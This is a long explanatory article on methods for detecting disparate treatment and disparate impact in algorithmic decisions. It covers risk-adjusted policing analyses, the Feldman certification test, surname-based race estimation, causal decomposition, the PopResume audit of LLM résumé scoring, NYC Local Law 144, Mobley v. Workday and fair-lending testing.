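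To check the method, Jung and colleagues simulated ten million stops in which race had no direct effect on frisks. By construction, the true risk-adjusted ratios were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. An analysis with all the controls found almost no gap, which correctly reflected the lack of disparate treatment but missed the disparate impact. The risk-adjusted method produced estimates very close to the true ratios.

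The third step matters because an officer may notice things that no form records. Jung and colleagues supposed that a hidden factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even under that assumption, officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians of equal risk.

Grossman and colleagues found a similar pattern in California. At most of the ten largest agencies, officers were more likely to search Black and Hispanic people than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying contraband. The researchers then looked for less discriminatory alternatives by building simple rules that an officer could apply by adding two small whole numbers and comparing the total with a threshold. At most agencies, such a rule would be expected to find at least as much contraband with fewer searches and smaller disparities. The researchers present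 this as suggestive evidence, since even a simple sum may be too much for a decision made in seconds.

### Limits of risk adjustment

The method needs an outcome that people can measure and agree on. Finding a weapon qualifies, but Grossman and colleagues doubt that college admissions have an equivalent. The method also needs enough past cases with known outcomes, and outcomes are known only for people whom officers searched or lenders approved.

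A biased outcome is a more serious problem, because the adjustment treats the bias as a justification for the disparity. The hospital program that selected patients by predicted cost would show little or no disparity after an adjustment for predicted cost, even though Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make the same objection to rearrest data, which reflect whom police decide to arrest as well as who commits crimes. Weapon recovery is a better measure in this respect, though officers record it only when they search.

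A single risk-adjusted figure can also hide opposite effects. In New York, officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than Black pedestrians among those at low risk, but less often among those at high risk. Which group appears worse off depends on how the analyst averages over risk, and the law has not settled how to do that.

A smaller disparity does not always mean that a group is better off. Grossman and colleagues imagine police who search 1% of Black residents and 1% of white residents because of furtive movements that predict nothing. If the police stopped using this criterion, the rates might fall to 0.5% for Black residents and 0.4% for white residents. Both groups would gain, but the disparity would rise from zero to 0.1 percentage points, so disparate impact law would not require the change.

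### Comparing error rates

A recent measure from economics compares judges' errors across groups instead of adjusting for risk. It calculates the gap in release rates between groups among defendants who would comply with the conditions of bail. It then calculates the same gap among defendants who would not comply, and combines the two. This is appealing because it compares people who would behave in the same way.

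Grossman and colleagues object that a judge cannot know in advance how anyone will behave. They also show that a judge who applies one standard to everyone can still fail the test. In their example, the judge detains all high-risk defendants, who have a 40% chance of violating bail, and releases all low-risk defendants, who have a 10% chance.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk defendants | 30 | 40 |
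| Low-risk defendants | 70 | 60 |
| Would comply if released | 81 | 78 |
| Would comply, and judge releases them | 63 (78%) | 54 (69%) |

The nine-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of risks. To close it, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk ones. Statisticians call this the problem of *inframarginality*.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has suggested using unequal error rates only as a reason to investigate further. Grossman and colleagues reply that selection rates already serve this purpose and are easier for a court to understand. The choice of measure may not matter much where the groups have similar risks. At most of the California agencies, the error-rate measure and the risk-adjusted method gave broadly similar results.

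### Predicting the group from the data

The methods above require a record of decisions. Feldman and colleagues instead designed a test for an auditor who has the data but cannot see the model, which checks whether *any* model that uses those data could fail the four-fifths rule. If nobody can predict an applicant's group from the other features, no model that uses only those features can favour one group much over the other.

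The test measures prediction by the *balanced error rate*, the average of a predictor's error rates on the two groups:

BER = [P(guess B | group A) + P(guess A | group B)] / 2

Averaging the two groups' error rates matters when the groups differ in size. If 950 of 1,000 people belong to A, someone who always guesses A is wrong only 5% of the time, but their balanced error rate is (0% + 100%) / 2, or 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

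The next step is to find how low the error must be if a model has a disparate impact. Let β be the share of group B that the model approves, and s the share of group A. If the model fails the four-fifths rule, then β/s ≤ 0.8, which means s ≥ 1.25β. An auditor can turn this model into a predictor of group by guessing A for everyone it approves and B for everyone it refuses. The guess is wrong for the members of A whom the model refuses, a share of 1 − s, and for the members of B whom it approves, a share of β. So

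BER = (1 − s + β) / 2 ≤ (1 − 1.25β + β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

Any model that fails the four-fifths rule therefore yields a predictor with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8. If even the best predictor has a higher error rate, no model that approves B at rate β can fail the rule, and the auditor can certify the data.

In the lending example, the best way to predict group from postcode is to guess A for northerners and B for southerners. This is wrong for 100 of the 500 people in each group, so the balanced error rate is 0.20. Rule 2 approves 20% of group B, which gives a threshold of 0.5 − 0.2/8 = 0.475. Since 0.20 is below 0.475, the auditor cannot certify the data.

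A failed test shows only that a model using the data could have a disparate impact. With the same data, a lender could instead approve 300 people at random in each district, which would approve about 60% of each group. Feldman and colleagues also state the converse, that some model can always fail the rule if the data have an error below the threshold, but their proof works only if that model approves B at the same rate β. Suppose the only feature is one that 65% of A and 60% of B have. The balanced error rate is (0.35 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.475, which does not exceed the threshold for β = 0.2. Yet the model most unfavourable to B, which approves only people with the feature, has an impact ratio of 0.92.

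### When the test says little

The threshold becomes useless as β approaches zero, because 1/2 − β/8 approaches 1/2. Random guessing has a balanced error rate of 1/2, so no optimal predictor has a higher one. Certification would then require features that reveal practically nothing about the group. Suppose a company hires 2 in 1,000 applicants from A and 1 in 1,000 from B. The impact ratio is 0.5, but guessing applicants' groups from these decisions would give a balanced error rate of 0.4995.

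Sampling error makes this worse. With 500 people in each group, an error rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.016, so an auditor could barely distinguish 0.475 from the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The threshold falls as β rises, so a certificate calculated for one approval rate also covers models that approve a larger share of group B, but not models that approve a smaller share. Feldman and colleagues recommend using the lowest plausible value of β. They also warn that an employer could lower β by interviewing many members of B without hiring them, which would make discrimination harder to detect with this test. But this would worsen the ordinary impact ratio if everyone interviewed counted as an applicant.

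Certification also depends on the quality of the predictor. Two yes-or-no features might always match for members of A and always differ for members of B, with each answer equally common in both groups. Neither feature alone helps predict the group, so a logistic regression with no interaction term gives both a weight of zero and does no better than chance. A model that can compare the two features predicts the group perfectly. An auditor using the regression would certify the data, even though a lender using the other model could refuse every member of B.

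Feldman and colleagues tested the method on promotion exams for 118 firefighters, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 US census records. They ran three simple types of classifier on the original data and on versions altered to make each person's group harder to predict. Almost all the combinations that passed had impact ratios above 0.8, and the few exceptions were close to that threshold. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the certificates would remain valid for the more flexible models that lenders can now use. Those models can also help auditors, because a better predictor makes the test more sensitive.

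### When nobody has recorded the group

All these methods require data on which group at least some people belong to. Under the federal hiring guidelines, employers are expected to keep records by race and sex. If an employer has not, the EEOC and other agencies may infer adverse impact where a group is underrepresented in the job. In July 2026, the Trump administration sought to end a separate, 60-year-old requirement for annual reports on the make-up of companies' workforces, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Lenders often have less information than employers, because US rules generally bar them from asking about race except for certain loans, such as mortgages.

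Auditors can instead estimate race from names and addresses. A widely used American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname and updates them with figures for the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and an applicant with that name lives in the north, where 20% of B and 80% of A live. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is

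(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

This assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in the north. Surnames also vary in how much they reveal about race. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the estimate for them relies heavily on the address.

The auditor can then assign each applicant to the more likely group, or count each one fractionally, with this applicant as 0.37 of a member of B and 0.63 of a member of A. Both approaches can be badly wrong. The table shows the gaps an auditor would find in the lending example if they estimated group from district alone.

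| | True gap | Gap using the more likely group | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 | 60 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Staff decisions | 30 points | 18 points | 11 points |

Under Rule 2, the first approach exaggerates the disparity because the estimate and the decision depend on the same feature. It counts every northerner as a member of A, including the 100 members of B whom the lender approved. Using the probabilities gives the right answer because Rule 2 treats everyone in a district alike. But the staff treated members of A and B differently within each district, and both approaches hide much of the resulting gap because they mix the two groups together.

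The overall error rate alone is not enough to correct this. For the staff decisions, dividing the 18-point gap by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 gives the true gap of 30 points. The same calculation for Rule 2 gives an impossible gap of 167 points, because the errors there depend on the decision. An auditor could learn how the errors relate to the decisions by asking a random sample of approved and refused applicants to state their group. That works only if enough of them answer and those who answer resemble those who don't.

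## Can a disparity be divided into direct and proxy effects?

A disparity can be divided into direct and proxy effects, but only with assumptions about what causes what. An impact ratio combines every reason two groups fare differently, and causal methods try to split the overall gap among those reasons. The arithmetic is simple, but the assumptions are hard to check, and some scholars think they make no sense for race or sex.

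### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules the effect out, whereas a drawn arrow allows for an effect of zero.

The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) report in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments. It appeared in the overall figures because women applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. The usual diagram has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission.

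Different arrows in a causal diagram can produce the same overall gap. Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) illustrates this with two versions of a simplified college. In one, the college ignores sex, but 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which accept 80% of applicants, while other departments accept 10%. The college therefore admits 59% of men and 45% of women. In the other version, department does not affect admission, and the college admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap is 14 percentage points in both, but only the second college discriminates directly. Records of each applicant's department would distinguish these two colleges. In harder cases, different diagrams fit all the recorded data equally well.

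### Direct effects, indirect effects and common causes

Plečko and Bareinboim divide a gap into three parts:

- The *direct effect* is the change in the decision when the attribute changes and every other feature stays the same, as in an attribute-flip test.
- The *indirect effect* comes through features that the attribute influences, such as the choice of department.
- A *spurious* association comes from a common cause of the attribute and the outcome, so the attribute itself has no effect.

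They apply this to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, it rated non-white people high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Some of this gap might be a direct effect of race, some might be an indirect effect through criminal records, and some might exist only because the groups differ in age, which also predicts reoffending.

For a worked example, suppose the lender's model gives each applicant a score:

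score = 3 × financial rating − 2 (if the applicant is in group B)

Suppose also that membership of group B lowers a person's rating by 1.5 on average. An applicant from A with a rating of 10 scores 30. If only the group changes, the score falls to 28, so the direct effect is −2. If the rating also falls by the average 1.5, to 8.5, the score falls to 23.5. The indirect effect is 3 × −1.5 = −4.5, and the total effect is −6.5.

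When the model weights the rating differently in each group, the sizes of the direct and indirect effects depend on which change comes first. Suppose each unit adds 3 points for A but only 2 for B, with no separate penalty. The applicant's score would fall from 30 to 17. Changing the group first gives a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of −3. Changing the rating first gives a direct effect of −8.5 and an indirect effect of −4.5. The total is −13 either way, but to divide it, the analyst has to choose an order or average the two results.

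### Matching the effects to treatment and impact

Researchers commonly match direct effects to disparate treatment and indirect effects to disparate impact, as Lam (2024) does in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*. Plečko and Bareinboim also count spurious associations as disparate impact. Matching direct effects to disparate treatment draws on a court decision that Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal diagrams, cites in his textbook. According to Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

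Other researchers sort the effects differently. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) lists indirect effects under disparate treatment, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) suggests that disparate impact doctrine may cover all three parts.

None of these schemes fits the law exactly. If the lender chose Rule 2 to keep out group B, the direct effect would be zero, but the lender would have committed disparate treatment. In *James v Eastleigh*, sex affected the price of a swim only through pensionable age, and the House of Lords still found direct discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that a Title VII claimant can win by showing that race was a motivating factor, even if other factors also motivated the employer. The employer might have made the same decision anyway, in which case the direct effect would again be zero.

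Impact claims also involve a different causal question. Xiang (2021) notes in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that the Supreme Court, in a 2015 housing case, required a causal connection between the defendant's policy and the disparity. This differs from a causal connection between race and the features the policy uses, so Group B's applicants can challenge Rule 2 without explaining why most of them live in the south.

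### Justified and unjustified paths

An indirect effect can pass through both legitimate qualifications and proxies. Suppose the financial rating combines an applicant's repayment record with their district, and membership of B lowers the rating by 1 through the record and by 0.5 through the district. The indirect effect of −4.5 then divides into −3 through the record and −1.5 through the district. These are *path-specific effects*, each following one route through the diagram. If business necessity justifies using repayment records but not districts, the lender still has to account for the −1.5 and the direct −2, or 3.5 of the 6.5 points.

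Researchers often call unjustified paths *redlining*, though here the word does not imply intent. The diagram cannot show which paths are justified. Xiang gives the example of test scores in school admissions. Some people consider them an accurate measure of ability, while some research suggests that they underrate minorities and immigrants. Xiang expects courts to be sceptical of a developer's own classification of the paths, because the question is ultimately legal.

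A justified path may justify only a disparity of limited size. *Mind the Gap* distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Under both, the disparity that a path creates in a model's predictions must match the disparity it creates in the real outcome. Strong necessity places no limit on how much the disparity can grow when the decision-maker uses a cut-off to turn predictions into decisions. The model trained on the lender's biased staff decisions predicted an average approval chance of 50.4% for A and 39.6% for B. The 50% cut-off turned this 10.8-point gap in predictions into a 60-point gap in decisions.

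### The PopResume audit

In *PopResume* (March 2026), Yu and colleagues applied path-specific effects to résumé screening. The résumés they used reflect real differences in qualifications between groups, which let them measure effects that a name-swap audit misses.

They started with employed people aged 18 to 44 in the 2023 American Community Survey, a large government survey that records sex, race, age, state and education. They predicted each person's years of experience from a long-running study of households. First names came from Social Security records and surnames from census data. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with invented schools and employers. The applicants were nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

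Seven models scored the résumés from 0 to 100 against a job description. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini read them as text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2 8B and GPT-4o read them as images, with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read them both ways. With two protected attributes, this produced 120 cases. Yu and colleagues classified education and experience as justified qualifications, and name and state as proxies.

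The table shows four cases from the text résumés. Positive numbers mean an advantage for men or white applicants, and the parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model and job | Comparison | Total | Direct | Name and state | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, software developers | Men and women | −0.03 | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| Llama 3.1, teachers | Men and women | +0.98 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.83 |
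| Gemini, software developers | White and non-white | −0.77 | −0.06 | −0.75 | +0.05 |
| Gemini, accountants | Men and women | +1.08 | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 |

With GPT-4o mini, male developers gained 1.63 points from their education and experience and lost about the same amount for other reasons. An auditor who looked only at the total would miss both effects and conclude that the model treated male and female developers alike. Effects cancelled out in this way in six of the 120 cases. The total gap was also larger in Llama's scores for teachers than in Gemini's for developers, but most of Llama's gap came from qualifications, while nearly all of Gemini's came from names and states.

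The direct effects are harder to interpret. They were statistically significant in 49 of the 80 cases without photos, when chance alone would produce about four. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred race or sex from other details and used that inference. But under the published rules, the models could get information about sex only from the applicant's name, state, education and experience. An analysis that used all of these in full detail should have found no direct effect.

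The analysis sorted first names into male, female and neutral, states into four regions, and education into three levels, so that an associate's degree counted the same as a bachelor's. Any effect of the finer details would be counted as part of the direct effect. Sex and name are also hard to separate, because few men have women's names. The large, opposite effects for accountants may be one small effect that the method divided badly. The result for GPT-4o mini is more reliable in this respect, because the direct and name effects both favoured women. Together they offset the men's advantage in qualifications, however the method divides them.

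Photos give a clearer example of a direct effect because they show a person's sex and the analysis did not count them as proxies. InternVL2 favoured male construction labourers by 0.07 points without photos and by 7.16 points with them. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 such comparisons, but the generated photos may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses.

Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a known bias, which they could do by building one into a model. The models they studied are also old, and Gao and colleagues found that the direction of hiring bias reversed between model generations, so the figures are not reliable estimates for newer systems.

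### When the diagram is wrong

All these calculations assume that the diagram is correct and omits no common cause. In the lending example, the average gap of 6.5 points could have arisen in other ways.

| What produces the gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diagram | −2 | −4.5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| Group B has lower ratings only because it is younger | −2 | 0 | −4.5 | −6.5 |
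| The 2-point penalty is for missed payments, not group | 0 | −6.5 | 0 | −6.5 |

Suppose many families in group B immigrated recently, so its members are younger on average, and young people have lower ratings. Group membership then doesn't lower anyone's rating, and the 4.5 points are a spurious association. A lender who removed only the effects of group membership would leave those points in place.

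Suppose instead that the model ignores group but deducts 2 points for each missed payment, and that being in group B leads to one more missed payment on average. If the analyst's data omit missed payments, the analyst will mistake their effect for a direct effect of group, because the "direct" effect is whatever remains after accounting for the recorded features.

An unrecorded common cause can also hide discrimination. Suppose more able students at Berkeley were more likely to choose science, and social pressure kept all but the most able women away from it. Women in science departments would then be more able, on average, than the men. Equal admission rates within those departments would conceal a bias against women.

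More data of the same kind may not help. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that observation alone can almost never determine what would have happened under different conditions. When several diagrams are plausible, *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) suggests building a model that is approximately fair under all of them. Lam thinks the choice of diagram often depends on politics. An applicant's record will seem biased to people who attribute group differences to outside circumstances, and a fair measure to those who attribute them to individual behaviour.

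### Can race or sex be a cause?

Some statisticians have long objected that race cannot be a cause because no experimenter can assign it. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the problem is more fundamental. Causal diagrams assume *modularity*, the assumption that an analyst can change one arrow without changing the others. To find the direct effect of sex at Berkeley, for instance, the analyst changes sex while holding department fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that sex, as a social category, partly consists of facts such as which subjects people expect women to study.

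They compare this to religion. It would be odd to say that being Catholic causes a person to believe in the resurrection, or to ask what effect Catholicism has apart from its beliefs and practices. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but a religion without any of those beliefs and practices would no longer be Catholicism.

They also imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes. Rejecting people for their earlobes is irrational and unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because earlobes have no social significance. In their view, sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the same social pattern that the diagram represents as separate "effects" of sex. If they are right, the usual grounds for distinguishing direct from indirect effects fail, as do those for distinguishing intentional discrimination from disparate impact. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that detecting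 discrimination requires a moral theory of how to treat people fairly, given what these categories are.

The main reply is that the cause under study is the decision-maker's perception of race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, point out that a perception occurs at a particular time, so the analyst can hold fixed everything that came before it. Xiang distinguishes whether a company would have hired a woman if she had been born male from whether it would have hired her if it had perceived her as a man. Being born male might have changed her whole life, while the second question changes only the company's belief.

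This makes the question easier to answer but narrower. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) considers a prosecutor who reviews a file after an arrest. The analyst can ask how the prosecutor would have acted if the person in the file had seemed to be of another race. The answer leaves out any bias in the arrest itself.

*What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* disputes even the narrower version, arguing that people often perceive race and other relevant features together. A police officer, for example, might see the same gesture as threatening from a Black man and harmless from a white man. Changing the perceived race would then also change what the officer believes the man did. A language model could likewise interpret a career break differently under a woman's name than under a man's.

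*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) accepts part of the criticism. It estimates what a claimant would have been like in the other group by adjusting the features that group membership affects, then compares the claimant with people who resemble that estimate. This avoids holding everything else fixed, but the adjustments still require a causal model.

The objection matters less for some parts of the calculation than for others. In the lending example, an analyst can find the 2-point penalty and the 3 points per unit of rating by changing the inputs and running the model, without relying on a theory of race. The claim that membership of group B *lowers* the rating by 1.5 does depend on such a theory. An analyst who rejects that claim can still report that ratings in B are 1.5 lower on average, and that the model's use of them accounts for 4.5 points of the gap. That is closer to what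 an impact claimant has to prove, because the legal test concerns a practice's effect on the groups as they are.

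## What must an audit examine to find each form?

An auditor looking for disparate treatment needs the model's inputs, the ability to run altered cases, or records of why its designers made their choices. Finding disparate impact requires outcomes by group, the right pool of applicants to compare, and an account of the system's purpose. An auditor who collects only one kind of evidence can pass a system that discriminates in the other way. In the lending example, approval rates alone would not reveal that Rule 1 uses unequal thresholds, and changing an applicant's group would not reveal the disparity under Rule 2.

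### What each level of access can establish

| What the auditor has | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by group | Very little, since equal rates can hide unequal thresholds | The size of the disparity |
| The ability to submit test cases | Whether changing the group, or a signal of it, changes the decision | The disparity, but only if the test cases resemble real applicants |
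| The list of inputs | Whether the model takes the protected attribute or an obvious proxy | Which features to suspect, but not how much disparity they cause |
| Training data and the means to retrain | Whether the model still uses a feature after the auditor removes its link to the group | Whether a less discriminatory alternative exists |
| Design records | Whether someone chose a feature in order to exclude a group | What the model is for, and which alternatives the firm rejected |

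Often no single organisation has all the evidence an audit needs. When an employer buys screening software, the vendor has the training data and design records, while the employer knows who applied and who was hired. Both may lack data on the applicants' race, age or disabilities.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Under Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor test the tool's outcomes every year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city about the tool before using it.

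If the tool produces scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the overall median. This can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

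The city's rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, while another does the reverse. Each has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1.00.

The law omits age and disability, and it sets no minimum impact ratio. It doesn't require a search for alternatives or evidence that the tool predicts job performance, so the audit covers only the first step of an impact claim. It also doesn't require a test for disparate treatment, and a hiring tool that worked like Rule 1 would get a perfect impact ratio.

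Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

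The penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

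### Intent and impact in *Mobley v. Workday*

*Mobley v. Workday* is a federal lawsuit in California over hiring software that Workday sells to thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, brought the case in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

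The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), he had not plausibly alleged that Workday was an employment agency, but the court let him try again with other theories of liability.

His amended complaint alleged intentional discrimination by race and age, and disparate impact by race, age and disability. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and let the disparate impact claims proceed.

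The intent claims failed because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. Lin accepted that the software could have inferred Mobley's race and age from his résumé, which listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but Lin replied that awareness of a policy's effects is not enough, much as the Supreme Court had held in *Feeney*. Mobley may ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of intent.

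For the impact claims, Lin accepted the use of Workday's screening algorithms as the specific practice in dispute, without asking Mobley to name a particular feature. Workday objected that the tools varied from one employer to another, but she found it plausible that they shared a discriminatory component. For the disparity, she relied largely on Mobley's own rejections by many employers, in different industries, that all used Workday.

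That record was enough to begin a case, but it would be weak proof of a disparity between groups. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that chance of success, several hundred out of a million people who each applied 100 times would get no offers. To show a disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to compare the success rates of many applicants.

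Lin also had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable, since Title VII applies to employers. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that employers who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

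### Where the case stands

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a *collective action*, which other applicants over 40 can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it did not make recommendations and that applicants' qualifications varied too much for a joint case. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantaged people over 40 was a question common to all the applicants, however much weight each employer gave to the ratings.

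Mobley and three new plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin ruled on parts of the expanded case on June 22, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let the California claims continue because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its headquarters in the state. Workday could be directly liable for its own conduct there, regardless of whether its customers were liable or where the applicants lived.

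In the same ruling, Lin allowed a disability claim based on proxies. The plaintiff, who HR Dive reports has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that hiring algorithms can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it. She did not decide whether the tools are biased.

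In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring impact claims under the federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to represent much larger classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

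### The evidence the plaintiffs could not get

After two years of exchanging evidence, the plaintiffs still lack much of what an impact audit would need. They asked for the results of Workday's bias tests and for its customers' applicant data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in May 2026, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

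Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the company had run the tests to obtain legal advice, and it had not submitted the data to a regulator. A public statement that Workday tests for bias did not waive the privilege. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of their testing so that it is privileged too. A company can therefore use an internal audit to fix its model without having to disclose the audit to the people the model rejected.

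The applicant data belonged to the employers, and Beeler found that Workday had no right to demand it from them. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools for its hiring. Those reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates.

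Workday now cites gaps in the evidence as a reason to end the group claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In its filings, the company notes that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contained no ages. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people in the collective. Employers can switch the features on or off, and two different companies built them.

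One of Workday's arguments resembles an audit. The plaintiffs' sworn statements cover 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from both groups. This makes the rejections alone weaker evidence that the features had an effect. But the comparison does little to show whether the features matter, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A better test would compare selection rates by age at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on, relative to employers that never used it.

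### How lenders test for each form

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators about how this testing works. They contacted more than 100 people, partly through their own networks, and interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. The study therefore shows the range of practices better than how common each one is.

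Everyone interviewed at an institution covered by fair lending law described a unit responsible for compliance. To prevent disparate treatment, these lenders review a model's features one by one. They exclude protected attributes, ask whether each remaining feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and check whether it correlates strongly with a protected attribute. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of features. Because reviewers consider each feature separately, they can miss redundant encoding.

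Disparate impact testing usually covers only the models that affect customers most, such as those that approve loans or set prices. Most lenders have to estimate race from names and addresses. They then calculate impact ratios and similar measures, and look for differences that are statistically and practically significant.

One lawyer's firm compares the default rates that a model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap. This test can show whether the model exaggerates a difference in risk, but not whether another model would predict default equally well with less disparity. It also ignores how much a cut-off can widen the gap between groups.

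According to Black and colleagues, inspections motivate this work more than lawsuits do. Financial regulators can examine a lender's models without waiting for a complaint, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. One lawyer they interviewed said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". But an engineer reported that firms tested mostly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main lending regulation, so practices may have changed.

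### Why lenders separate builders from testers

Many lenders separate the people who build a model from those who test it for disparities, and only the testers see data on race or sex. Lenders do this to avoid disparate treatment. They fear that modelers who had the data might put race into a model, or that a court might think they had. At some firms, modelers can't see the test results either. One engineer said that modelers would learn only that they had to change the model, not how to change it.

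The separation provides some evidence against a claim of intent. A modeler who has never seen applicants' race is less likely to have chosen a feature because of it, though anyone can guess that a postcode is informative about race. The separation does not stop the model from learning proxies, and it makes any resulting disparity harder to fix. Several participants thought the arrangement had suited small, simple models but seriously impeded work on larger ones, and one engineer left a job partly because of it.

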